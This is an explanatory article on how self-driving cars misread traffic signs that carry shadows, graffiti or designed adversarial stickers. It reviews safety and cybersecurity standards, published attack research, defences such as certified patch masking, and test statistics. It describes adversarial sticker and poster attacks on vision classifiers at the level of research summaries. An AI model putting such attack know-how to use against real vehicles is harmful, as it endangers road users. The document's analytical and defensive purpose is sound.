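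R155 also requires the manufacturer to assess "any other relevant risk" beyond the listed threats, and to consider interactions with external systems. This doesn't exclude a change made only to the environment, but someone has to decide that the change is relevant. UNECE requires authorities to refuse approval if a manufacturer hasn't considered the listed threats, but for unlisted threats the authority has to use its own judgement. The authority also tests only a sample of the security measures, focusing on risks rated as high, so a manufacturer that rates sign attacks as low-risk may never have to demonstrate a defence against them.

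In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gao found R155's coverage of attacks on sensors limited and considered the general methods of ISO/SAE 21434 too vague to address attacks on a car's perception.

In the thesis, Gao also digitally pasted two patches at random positions on each sign in 600 images and ran an openly available detector on the images. Of 732 results, 20.08% were wrong, mostly because the detector missed a sign. Random stickers had barely affected classifiers on average in the tests by Bayzidi and colleagues. Gao's system may have done worse because it also had to find the sign. The test used only one detector, which sorted signs into three broad groups, but it suggests that a careless vandal could cause errors that cybersecurity rules were not meant to cover.

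The frameworks treat the three cases roughly as follows:

| Framework | Tree's shadow | Vandal's tag | Designed sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Missed, as there is no fault | Missed | Missed |
| ISO 21448 | Caught | Caught, on the most natural reading | Attack excluded, underlying weakness caught |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Caught, as an insufficient AI output | Caught | Weakness caught, but no chapter on attacks |
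| ISO/SAE 21434 | Missed, as there is no attacker | Probably missed, as the vandal had no such intent | Probably caught |
| UN R155 | Missed | Probably missed | Caught only if someone considers it relevant |

"Caught" means that the manufacturer should analyse the case, but the car may still misread the sign. A sticker designed to fool the car is the case most likely to be overlooked by both departments, since safety engineers can call it a security problem and security engineers can say that nobody has tampered with the car.

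### How hard is the attack?

A security analysis uses attack feasibility instead of the frequency of a hazard. ISO/SAE define feasibility as the ease of carrying out an attack successfully, and combine it with the size of the possible harm to get the risk. Feasibility is useful because attackers choose when and where to act, so past frequency may predict future attacks poorly.

One common way to rate feasibility considers five factors. For illustration, here is how a designed sticker compares with simply removing the sign:

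| Factor | Designed sticker | Removing the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Days to months | Minutes |
| Expertise | Machine learning and careful printing | Very little |
| Knowledge of the car | The car's own network, or a similar one | None |
| Opportunity | Access to a public road | Access to a public road |
| Equipment | Computer, printer and perhaps a car for testing | Ordinary tools |

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested in 2023 how much work such a sticker takes. They used a published method called GRAPHITE and had white-box access to the classifier. GRAPHITE starts with a pattern over the whole sign and repeatedly removes the parts that contribute least, until the attack stops working. The last version that worked becomes the sticker.

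They had to write much of the code themselves because the publication left out important settings and the public code had technical problems. Their version's success rate averaged 75.37% over many simulated changes of view and light, close to the original's average of 77.53%. With a different set of simulated changes, the average fell to 54.97%, which suggests that the method was partly tuned to its own test conditions.

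In another digital test, the attack succeeded 70% of the time under mild conditions. Changing the perspective alone reduced this to 23%, and combining changes reduced it to 7–18%. The researchers also printed patches on ordinary paper and stuck them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. Lighting made fairly little difference, but small changes in angle or distance could make the attack fail.

Hamon and Junklewitz conclude that such an attack would need a significant investment of resources and knowledge to work on a real road. This is good evidence that a published success rate doesn't mean an attack is ready to use. But they tested only one method in limited time, and much of their effort went into programming, which now takes much less work with AI tools. In 2025, Ma and colleagues fooled two production cars with posters. Feasibility ratings therefore have to be updated as methods improve,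 and R155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current.

### What the road owner has to do

Cleaning the sign is the road owner's job, and none of these frameworks covers it. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* recommends that road agencies keep signs clean and legible, replace damaged ones, and stop trees and shrubs from hiding them. It also requires agencies to have a method for keeping signs reflective enough at night.

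The manual's 11th edition, published in December 2023, added a part on automated vehicles. It encourages uniform signs, clear placement, and electronic displays that cameras can capture without flicker. These are mostly recommendations, and they set no limit on how much graffiti or shade a sign may have.

EU Directive 2019/1936 requires member states to pay "specific attention" to whether human drivers and automated driver assistance systems can detect and read road signs. This makes machine readability a public concern, but the directive sets no minimum sign condition that carmakers can count on. It mainly covers motorways and other major roads, whereas driverless taxis mostly work on city streets, where graffiti is probably more common.

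Rules on vegetation generally aim to keep signs visible. In England, for example, the Highways Act 1980 lets an authority order a landowner to cut back a tree that obstructs drivers' view. A branch that shades a sign from 5 m to one side may not obstruct anyone's view, so the authority probably could not use this power. An inspector would also have little reason to act, because the sign would look readable and the shadow might have moved by the time of the visit.

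Laws against defacing signs cover graffiti and stickers whatever the motive. California's Vehicle Code, for instance, prohibits defacing an official sign or attaching anything to it without authority. It also prohibits unofficial signs that imitate official ones or are meant to direct traffic, which would cover many of the posters used in appearing attacks. Such laws may deter people, but cars still have to cope with a defaced sign until someone repairs it.

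Repair depends on someone noticing the problem. Residents will report a stop sign covered in paint, but probably not a small sticker that leaves the word "stop" legible. R155 requires manufacturers to report new attacks to the vehicle approval authority at least once a year, but that authority doesn't maintain signs.

### Why not just steal the sign?

Some researchers doubt that designed stickers matter much in practice, because anyone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can remove the stop sign or cover it with a bag. That takes minutes and also endangers human drivers. Hamon and Junklewitz reason that if an attacker can get the same result with fewer resources, a security analyst shouldn't rate the elaborate attack as very likely. They add that random changes to a sign might have a similar effect.

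This is convincing as an argument about motive. People have always damaged and stolen road signs, and society manages the risk with repairs, criminal law and the caution of other drivers. It would be odd to keep a car off the road because of an attack that takes months to prepare when someone can do more damage by removing the sign with a wrench. A driverless car with a good map may even cope better with a stolen stop sign than a human driver who doesn't know the area, since the map still shows the sign.

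Comparing stickers to sign theft assumes that both have the same effect, but a sticker that fools only machines can go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose 5,000 human drivers and 100 driverless taxis pass a junction each day. If the road owner replaces a stolen sign after one day, 5,100 vehicles have passed without it. A sticker that stays up for three months affects 9,000 taxi trips, but no human driver has a reason to report it, so the taxi company may be the only one able to detect the problem.

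A pattern that fools one car may also fool every other car with the same software, and other people can print copies, whereas a stolen sign affects one junction. Hamon and Junklewitz accept that their analysis would change substantially if an attack hit a whole fleet. They mention that attackers could break into a company's servers to interfere with many cars at once, which R155 clearly covers. Stickers spread much more slowly, because someone has to put up each one by hand. The manufacturer can also fix the weakness across the fleet with one software update, which is impossible with human drivers.

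Human drivers can also use other clues when a sign is missing or unreadable, such as a line across the road or heavier traffic on the crossing road, or they may slow down because they feel unsure. A driverless car can use some of these clues if its designers have provided for them. But if its network misclassifies a stop sign with high confidence, nothing in that output will make the car slow down, and nobody on board is responsible for noticing the mistake.

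The stolen-sign argument shows that a rational attacker might prefer removing a sign to altering it with printed stickers. It doesn't apply to a tree's shadow, which no attacker chooses, or to a casual vandal, who isn't looking for the most efficient way to cause a crash. A manufacturer can reasonably use the argument to lower its estimate of deliberate attacks, but not to leave shaded and painted signs out of its safety analysis.

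## Which defences work, and what can be proved about them?

To reduce the errors that painted and shaded signs cause, a manufacturer can train the network on such signs, look for suspicious patches, compare readings across frames, check them against a map and other sensors, and make the car slow down when the evidence conflicts. The most developed proofs concern small stickers and depend on narrow assumptions.

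### Training on altered signs

The simplest defence is to add altered signs, with their correct labels, to the training pictures. Adversarial training does this with the most harmful alterations the computer can find:

> ordinary training: minimise over θ the average of J( f(x), y )  
> adversarial training: minimise over θ the average of [ the largest J( f(x with s), y ) over all permitted s ]

Here θ stands for the internal numbers of the classifier f, y is the correct label for picture x, J is the loss, and s is an alteration such as a shadow. Each round of training has to search for the worst s for every picture. Zhong and colleagues found this too slow for shadows and trained on random shadows instead, which raised the share of pictures that withstood their attack from about 2% to 41% for US signs and from 10% to 26% for German ones.

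Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, improved on this by giving the network an extra input. Alongside the colour picture, it receives an edge map, a black and white drawing of the outlines in the picture. The outline of a digit usually survives in shade, although the shadow adds an outline of its own. They also trained on random shadows and on rotated and sheared copies of the pictures, so the edge map may not deserve all the credit. Their results for German signs give the share of pictures that withstood the attack:

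| Lightness left in the shadow | No defence | Random shadows in training | Edge map as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.63% | 15.89% | 75.41% |
| 0.43 | 9.53% | 28.38% | 78.02% |
| 0.70 | 33.27% | 55.30% | 85.46% |

The edge map lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about one percentage point. The search still found a harmful shadow of average darkness for more than a fifth of the signs, and the researchers consider the defence insufficient for critical tasks.

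Training also helps against patches of light. Hsiao and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures made with their own attack, which cut the attack's daytime success rate from 61–82% to 12–21%, depending on the classifier. Three ways of cleaning up pictures before classification, including JPEG compression, changed the success rate by only a few percentage points and sometimes raised it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that classifiers reached only about 50% accuracy on ten German sign types when the brightness changed between day and night. Training with computer-made daytime versions of dark pictures added 10 to 20 points.

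Some training methods need no attacks. LAMDA, by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, teaches the network to match each picture to a written description such as "white sign, red border, number 50". The text is used only in training, so the finished network runs as fast as before. LAMDA raised one network's accuracy on shadowed German signs from 61.4% to 73.9%. The team also tested nine other defences that need little computation, and each lowered accuracy for at least one combination of network, attack and sign collection. But the attack pictures were made to fool other classifiers, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker targeted the defended network.

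Researchers measured many of these gains on the two classifier designs from 2017, which Pavlitska and colleagues found much easier to fool than general-purpose networks. A defence may add less to a network that is already harder to fool. Training also prepares a network mainly for the kinds of damage in its examples, and a manufacturer can't collect every kind of graffiti.

### Looking for the patch

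Another approach is to have the software look for a region of the image that seems out of place, such as a sticker, and blank it out or fill it in before classifying the sign. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) warns that defences can be weak against patches or image noise they weren't developed for, and that a shortage of public patch collections holds back work on detection. An attacker who knows the method can also design a patch that evades it. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that this happened to two early defences.

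A detection method called Minority Reports places a mask at many positions in the picture and raises an alarm if the resulting labels disagree in a suspicious way. One test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 general categories, and allowed a square patch covering 2% of the picture. At its most sensitive setting, the method guaranteed for 74.3% of the pictures that no such patch could cause an undetected error. At a setting that kept accuracy on pictures without a patch at around 84%, the guarantee covered about 60%.

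An alarm doesn't identify the sign, though. Harmless stickers might also set off the alarm, which would be a nuisance in a city where many signs have them. A shadow may be harder to detect this way because it has no texture of its own.

### A proof for one sticker

PatchCleanser also uses masks, but it recovers the label instead of just raising an alarm. It offers certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that a model's output cannot change under a defined set of perturbations. Here the set contains every patch up to a given size, in any position and with any pattern, even one designed by an attacker who knows the whole system.

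At least one mask must completely cover the patch, wherever it is. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures 32 pixels wide and patches 5 pixels wide. The masks are 9 pixels wide, and each starts 5 pixels after the previous one. Neighbouring masks therefore overlap by 4 pixels, so a patch that sticks out of one mask fits inside the next. Six positions in each direction are enough, which gives 36 masks.

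The software classifies the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time, and then follows three rules:

1. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each masked picture with a minority label and adds every possible second mask. If the label never changes, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

Engineers can check in advance whether this procedure protects a given test picture. They take the clean picture x, with correct label y, and test one condition:

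> f( x with masks i and j ) = y, for every choice of i and j  
>
> pairs of different masks: 36 × 35 / 2 = 630  
> the same mask twice, which is just a single mask: 36  
> pictures to classify: 630 + 36 = 666

If all 666 labels are right, no patch of the permitted size can make the software return a wrong label. Suppose someone adds a patch to the picture. At least one mask, M, covers it completely, and with M in place the picture is identical to the clean picture with the same mask, so its label is right. If all 36 labels agree, they must therefore all be right. If they disagree, a wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because adding M hides the patch and restores the right label. If the right label is in the minority, the picture masked by M passes the second round, because adding any second mask gives one of the 666 correctly labelled pictures, so the software returns the right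 label instead of falling back on the wrong majority.

On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the picture, Xiang and colleagues' defended network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defence. Its certified accuracy, the share of pictures that passed the full check, was 62.1%. The other 37.9% have no guarantee, although many of them may be safe in practice.

The method almost completely failed on road signs at first. Saxena and colleagues tried it on 2,000 German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture:

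| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy with the defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Normal | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| Small network | With masks | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | With masks | 93.7% | 60.0% |

Many signs differ only in a small central symbol, which is why the normally trained networks failed and why ordinary stickers can be so harmful. With the small network, a mask at the edge of the picture caused an error rate of about 3%, but one over the centre caused 50–59%. None of the 651 speed limit signs passed the check. Training the networks on pictures covered by pairs of the same masks, with extra emphasis on the centre, produced the much higher figures in the table. Such training cannot help if two masks completely hide the digit that distinguishes a 30 from an 80, because the picture then no longer shows which limit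 applies.

Even the best result leaves 40% of the signs without a guarantee. The defence also lowers ordinary accuracy, which was 99.2% for ResNet-50 with normal training and no masks. In a test with digital adversarial patches designed to fool the undefended network, the mask-trained ResNet-50 with the defence read 85.7% of signs correctly, compared with 76.6% for the normally trained network with no defence.

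PatchCleanser is also slow. In its most accurate setting, it took an average of 672 milliseconds per ImageNet picture on a single graphics processor of the time, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel about 9 m. A setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. Newer processors are faster, and a car could process the masked pictures in parallel or check only some frames.

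### Newer certificates

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops the second round of masks. It covers each possible patch position several times, usually six, and decides by counting labels. It reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. But its theorems prove only that the masks cover every position often enough, and the final count seems to have a gap. If the labels disagree, the software returns a label that appears exactly six times. An attacker might get six of the pictures in which the patch is still visible to agree on a wrong label. The theorems don't rule this out, so the 75.5% is not yet as trustworthy as PatchCleanser's lower figure.

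The PatchCleanser check starts with a clean picture and its correct label, but a car on the road doesn't have the label, and its picture may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that if a patch has already changed the classifier's label, the earlier masking methods can't certify that picture, whereas their method can by using up to four masks at once. On ImageNet pictures where a patch had fooled the undefended classifier, it recovered and certified the right label in 35.1% of cases for patches 16 pixels wide and 24.8% for patches 32 pixels wide. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, so these patches covered about 0.5% and 2% of the area.

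A car might rely on readings with this kind of certificate and treat the rest with more caution. However, the certificate only means that the patch hasn't changed the label. If the network would have misread the clean sign, the certified reading can also be wrong.

### Where the guarantee stops

These guarantees mostly assume a single patch of limited size, whereas graffiti is often scattered across a sign. Xiang and colleagues extended PatchCleanser to two patches by using pairs of masks in place of single masks, so that the check has to consider up to four masks at a time. With 36 masks, the number of pictures to classify grows quickly:

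> one patch, up to 2 masks: 666 pictures  
> two patches, up to 4 masks: 66,711 pictures  
> three patches, up to 6 masks: about 2.4 million pictures

Certified accuracy also falls when the same area is split between two patches. On 500 ImageNet pictures, it was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the picture but 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each. Zhou and colleagues report that two rival methods could certify nothing against two patches that were each at least 48 pixels wide, or about 4.6% of the picture.

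PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is also low for large patches. On ImageNet, it was 20.5% for a single patch covering a quarter of the picture. If a shadow can fall on either half of a sign, the set of masks must include one for each half. Together these hide the whole sign, so no classifier could pass the certification check.

The guarantee also covers only the classifier, not the detector that first has to find the sign. Detection seemed to be the weaker step for signs in ordinary shade. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to networks that list several objects in one picture, and researchers have worked separately on certified detectors. A complete guarantee for a car would have to cover every step from the camera to the driving decision.

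### Can a guarantee cover brightness?

Masking is pessimistic for shadows because it treats the shaded area as lost. A shadow only darkens that area, and the digits are usually still visible. A guarantee for shadows should therefore limit how the pixels can change instead of how many change.

Wang, Mayor and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far a shadow of a given darkness can change a pixel's colour values. Engineers can therefore treat shadows as perturbations with a maximum size per pixel, for which certification methods exist. But the limit is very loose. At average darkness, it allows a change of 57 on a lightness scale of 0 to 100, and it lets every pixel change independently, which no shadow does. The robustness figures in their table were measured using attacks and have not been proved.

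Randomised smoothing is another method. It classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and takes the most common label, which gives a guarantee for small changes anywhere in the picture. The size of a change is usually the straight-line distance between the two pictures. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and if each runs from 0 to 1, a guarantee up to a distance of 1 covers very little:

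> brightness change in the whole picture: 1 / √3,072 ≈ 0.018, or about 2% of the scale  
> distance for a shadow that lowers half the values by 0.5: 0.5 × √1,536 ≈ 20

The shadow is about 20 times too large for this guarantee, even though a person could still read the sign easily.

Robustness to uniform changes in brightness should be easier to prove directly, because only one number varies. Engineers could divide the brightness range into short intervals and calculate limits on the network's output in each one. Testing many brightness levels would not prove robustness, because the label could change between two of them. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021) sets out the kind of specification a proof would need, with limits for changes in brightness, contrast and colour on German signs. Real shadows are harder, because even a triangular shadow of variable darkness takes seven numbers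 to describe, and a tree's shadow takes many more. Certified accuracy figures for realistic tree shadows on signs are hard to find.

### Agreement across frames

A car can also wait to act on a sign until it has read the sign the same way several times. In Mishra and colleagues' system, voting and related rules raised the share of correctly labelled signs by about ten percentage points. But waiting for five readings at ten per second takes half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m.

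The rule also protects against invented signs at the expense of hidden ones. Suppose a car takes 20 independent readings as it approaches. One attack invents a sign in 10% of the readings, and another hides a real sign in 70% of them:

| Readings needed to accept a sign | Drives with an invented sign | Drives with a hidden sign |
|---|---|---|
| One | 88% | Less than 0.1% |
| Three in a row | 1.6% | 69% |

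Real frames are not independent, so the actual differences would be smaller, but in the same direction. A designer could set a different rule for each sign, for example by accepting a stop sign after one good reading but a higher speed limit only after several.

No such rule helps if the error is the same in every frame, as it nearly was in the outdoor shadow test by Zhong and colleagues.

### The map trade-off

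A map can correct an error that appears in every frame, but it can also overrule a correct reading of a temporary sign, such as a lower limit at roadworks. The car therefore needs to judge which source is more likely to be wrong, and this depends on the place. Here are two cases with invented figures:

> **A stop sign on the map that the camera doesn't see**  
> the camera misses a real sign: 1 in 200  
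> someone has removed the sign since the last map update: 1 in 10,000  
> the map is right in about 98% of disagreements  
>
> **A temporary sign at roadworks that is not on the map**  
> there really is such a sign: 1 in 20  
> the camera invents one: 1 in 1,000  
> the camera is right in about 98% of disagreements

A car can miss a defaced stop sign if it always trusts its camera, or a temporary speed limit if it always trusts its map. A more cautious rule is to obey whichever source is stricter, so that the car stops if either one indicates a stop sign and drives at the lower of the two speed limits. This handles both cases, but the car will drive too slowly wherever the map still has an old, lower limit, and it will obey a fake stop sign on a poster.

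The strict rule doesn't help with a defaced temporary sign either. The map has no record of the sign, and if the camera misreads it, both the map and the camera may give a speed limit that is too high. A company could reduce this risk by getting notice of roadworks from the road authority, or by having its cars report new signs to each other. Keeping the map up to date this way costs money, and the cars' cameras can introduce errors into it.

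### Other sensors and other traffic

Lidar can check a sign's shape. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) proposes determining the shape first and then limiting the classifier to signs with that shape. If the lidar detects an octagon, for example, the car can rule out every speed limit sign. The paper's measurements suggest that stickers and changes in light don't affect the shape that lidar records.

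Checking a sign's shape with lidar works well for stop signs, which have a unique shape, but not for telling one speed limit from another. Snow or leaves at the edge of a sign can also change its apparent shape. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, a sign 75 cm wide gets about nine measurements across its width at 50 m and only four at 100 m, which may be too few to distinguish an octagon from a circle. The sensor also adds to the price of the car.

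The behaviour of other vehicles is weaker evidence. If the cars ahead all stop at a junction, there is probably a reason to stop, but this evidence is missing on an empty road. In a city with many driverless taxis, the car ahead may run the same software and make the same mistake.

### Slowing down when unsure

When the evidence conflicts, the car can slow down to get a better look. With gentle braking of 3 m/s², it needs about 32 m to stop from 50 km/h but about 12 m from 30 km/h. A car that slows to 30 km/h can therefore delay its decision until it is 12 m from the stop line, where the sign looks nearly three times as wide as it did at 32 m.

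It is hard to tell when a classifier's reading of a sign is unreliable. The classifier's own confidence is a poor guide, because an attack can produce a wrong label with high confidence. In a digital test by Pavlitska and colleagues, one network labelled an altered stop sign as a 45 mph limit with 99.99% confidence. Disagreement between the camera and the map or lidar is a better warning, as is disagreement between masked versions of the same picture.

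A false alarm can cause a collision, since the driver behind may not expect a car to brake for no visible reason. If a fleet passes 300,000 signs a day that don't require it to slow down, and its defence raises a false alarm at 1% of them, its cars will slow down needlessly 3,000 times a day. A vandal could also exploit this caution. Xiang and colleagues point out that if a system is allowed to give no answer, an attacker can force that result every time, which is a serious weakness when there is no human to take over. A sticker that makes every driverless taxi stop at a junction is much less dangerous than one that makes them drive through it, but it could still block the street until someone cleans the sign or the company updates its cars with what the sign says.

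## What tests would show that sign recognition can be relied on?

Even a manufacturer that builds in all these defences has to test its cars to find out how often they misread painted or shaded signs. European law already requires a test of sign reading, but only for speed limits and mostly on signs in good condition.

### The EU test for speed limit signs

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires both a check on individual signs and a long drive for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), the system that warns drivers who exceed the limit. A technical service (a testing body that works with the approval authority) selects at least three different numerical speed limit signs, including electronic ones, and sets them up on a track or a public road. The car's map must not contain these signs, so the car can't take the limit from the map. A tester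 drives past each sign at more than the posted speed, and the car must display the correct limit within two seconds of passing it. The car fails if it reads even one sign wrong. At least three signs without a plain number, such as those that end a limit, get a similar test. For all other signs in the EU's catalogue, the manufacturer submits documents.

The long drive covers 400 km of public roads, at least a quarter of it in towns, a quarter on country roads and a quarter on motorways or similar roads. At least 15% of the distance must be in the dark. The car passes if it determines the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road, so it can be wrong for up to 40 km and still pass. The manufacturer, the technical service and the approval authority agree on the route in advance.

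Both parts require signs in good condition. Under the regulation, a sign must have no significant damage that affects its appearance, such as vandalism. Nothing may cover any part of the sign, including foliage, snow or dirt. The driver must have a clear view of it for at least one second, in weather that doesn't affect visibility.

A sign with heavy graffiti is therefore outside the test. A sign with a small sticker probably is too, because the sticker covers part of it, although someone could argue that the damage isn't significant. Shaded signs seem to be included, because the regulation requires correct readings in "all illumination conditions without direct blinding sunlight" and makes no exception for shade. A car should therefore be able to read a clean sign under a tree. However, the technical service doesn't have to test this and can put all its signs in even light.

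In the preamble, the European Commission acknowledges that ISA will encounter vandalised and manipulated signs. It says the driver must therefore remain responsible, and that ISA is a "best-effort" system that doesn't need the capability of a self-driving system. That standard is reasonable for a dashboard warning, but it makes passing the test very weak evidence that a driverless car can rely on its sign recognition. Such a car may also switch ISA off while an automated system controls its speed, and the test doesn't cover stop signs.

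One principle in the preamble gives a numerical sign on the road precedence over any other information in the car. This could make altered signs more of a problem, because a misread sign can override a correct map.

### Longer drives for consumer ratings

Euro NCAP, which publishes voluntary safety ratings for new cars, has a longer road test. Until 2025 it used a 100 km route, according to its *On-road driving*, and it now drives each model at least 2,000 km through three or more countries. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) awards two points for showing the correct speed limit over more than 80% of the distance and two more for handling a similar share of events correctly. Events are mainly changes in the legal or displayed limit. Counting them reveals errors at limit changes that the EU's distance measure can hide.

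At least 60% of the test driving in each country is on highways and only 5–10% is on urban roads, where graffiti is probably more common. The rules for speed limit accuracy neither exclude damaged signs nor count them separately. A car could therefore earn full marks while misreading most of the signs with graffiti, if the route had few of them.

The recordings from these drives could be more useful than the scores. Euro NCAP's *On-Road Evaluation Sensing System & Guidance* (2026) requires a front camera that captures speed limit signs legibly from 5 to 20 m away, by day and night, and another that films the dashboard. The laboratory therefore has a picture of each sign and a record of what the car displayed. Someone could label the signs that have paint, stickers or shade on them and calculate an error rate for each group. If 1 in 200 signs were affected, 3,000 signs would include only about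 15 of them, so Euro NCAP would have to combine results from many routes.

### Documents, simulation, track and road

Testing an automated driving system (ADS) requires a wider range of evidence. The new UN rules, which include UN Regulation 185, combine simulation, track tests and road tests with a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Authorities judge whether this evidence is suitable and may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Each kind of evidence could show something different about altered signs:

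| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Document audit | Whether the manufacturer looked for errors caused by paint, stickers and shade, and what it found | Auditors depend on what the manufacturer recorded |
| Simulation | How the car responds to thousands of combinations of artefact, light, distance and speed | The simulated artefact may not affect the camera and network as a real one would |
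| Track test | How the whole car responds to a known artefact, compared with a clean sign | Testers can try only a limited number of signs |
| Public-road test | How often real artefacts cause errors, including kinds that nobody anticipated | Altered signs are uncommon, and testers can't deface signs in use |

An auditor could start by asking how many painted signs the test data contains and how many of them the car misread. If the manufacturer doesn't know, the safety case has no evidence about painted signs. On a track, testers can hang a real branch so that it casts a shadow on a sign, or block the view of crossing traffic so that the car has to rely on the sign. They should run each test both with and without the sign in the car's map. A good map could hide a poor camera system, but testing only without the sign in the map would make the car look worse than it is at permanent signs.

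Whether an assessor tests altered signs may depend on the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN documents on vehicle rules, describes proposed guidance from spring 2026 on how assessors choose their own tests. The guidance would let them consider the system's description and the claims in its safety case, use simulation, and test at the edge of the operational design domain (ODD) or outside it. An assessor has less reason to test partially covered signs if the manufacturer never claims that its car can handle them, so the authority should ask every manufacturer about such signs.

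The guidance isn't final, but the UN's vehicle forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In September 2026, the United Kingdom also pointed out that Regulation 185 contains some requirements with no specific provisions for assessing them, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

### Is the simulated shadow good enough?

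Manufacturers have to demonstrate the credibility of all their test methods, including simulation, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. For a shadow or sticker, this means showing that the car's software makes the same mistakes with the simulated version as with a real one. It isn't enough for the picture to look realistic to a person. A suitable check would have four steps:

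1. Use the car's own camera to photograph real signs with real shadows and stickers, from measured positions and at known times.
2. Recreate each view in the simulator, with the sun, branch, sign and camera in the same places.
3. Compare the pictures, including how dark the shadow is, how blurred its edge is and how much its colour changes.
4. Run the car's software on both sets of pictures and compare the results view by view.

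Comparing the pictures would catch some of the simplifications in published research, such as the sharp edges and unchanged colours of the triangular shadows that Zhong and colleagues used. Stickers are harder to simulate at night. The sign's coating reflects headlights back towards the car but an ordinary sticker doesn't, so the sticker can look much darker at night than by day. A program that pastes the sticker onto a finished photograph misses both this effect and the way the camera adjusts its exposure.

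The results have to match for individual views, not just on average. Suppose engineers compare 200 pairs of views, with these invented results:

> software misreads both views: 8  
> misreads only the real view: 12  
> misreads only the simulated view: 4  
> reads both correctly: 176  
>
> overall agreement = (8 + 176) / 200 = 92%  
> real errors that also occur in the simulator = 8 / (8 + 12) = 40%

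The simulator's results match the real ones 92% of the time, but mainly because most readings are correct in both. It misses 60% of the errors it is supposed to find, so a simulated test that found no errors would be weak evidence that sign recognition is reliable. Engineers also need to keep some picture pairs for the final check only, because otherwise they could adjust the simulator until it matched those particular pictures.

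The simulator's flaws matter more when an algorithm searches for harmful shadows, because the algorithm keeps whatever causes an error, including unrealistic details that no real shadow would have. Testers should therefore recreate the worst simulated cases with real objects. They also need to recreate some cases the car passed, or they won't discover which dangers the simulator misses.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) has a long annex on checking whether a virtual environment reproduces the conditions that disturb cameras, radar and lidar. Its camera scenarios cover occlusion, loss of contrast or fine detail, and overexposure. A sticker is similar to an occlusion, but a shadow across the face of a sign doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, so it would need its own scenario and comparison with real photographs.

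Such checks may soon matter for other vehicle rules too. GlobalAutoRegs reports that UN experts are discussing a proposal, based on the ADS regulation, to allow simulation as an alternative to physical tests under those rules.

### How many signs are enough?

Suppose a car drives past n altered signs and responds correctly to all of them. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

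> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05  
> n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3  
> for a small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p  
> therefore p ≈ 3/n

| Encounters without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% (from the exact formula) |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The three numerical signs in the EU test are therefore enough to catch a system that hardly works, but they can't show that errors are rare. A single failure in n encounters raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 then takes about 47,000 encounters. Testers must set the number of encounters in advance, since a manufacturer could otherwise keep testing until it gets a good result.

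No rule sets 1 in 10,000 as the target for altered signs. In the earlier rough calculation, a fleet of 3,000 cars that misread 1 in 20 signs with a troublesome artefact had a dangerous event about once a week. If the fleet misread 1 in 10,000, with everything else unchanged, it would have one about every nine years. A manufacturer with weaker safeguards would need a lower misreading rate.

Collecting the encounters by ordinary driving is slow. If 1 in 200 signs has a troublesome artefact, a car has to pass 6 million signs to encounter 30,000 such signs. One car passing 100 signs a day would need about 164 years. Testing the safety of a whole ADS this way is even harder. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association cites an estimate of 11 billion miles for 95% confidence, and notes that similar testing would have to start again whenever the system changes.

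A fleet of 3,000 cars could pass 6 million signs in 20 days, but many of them would be the same signs. If a car reads a painted sign correctly on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday, so the second pass adds little information. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of encounters:

> effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)  
> n = total number of passes  
> m = number of passes per sign  
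> ρ = how similar the results are for the same sign, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical)

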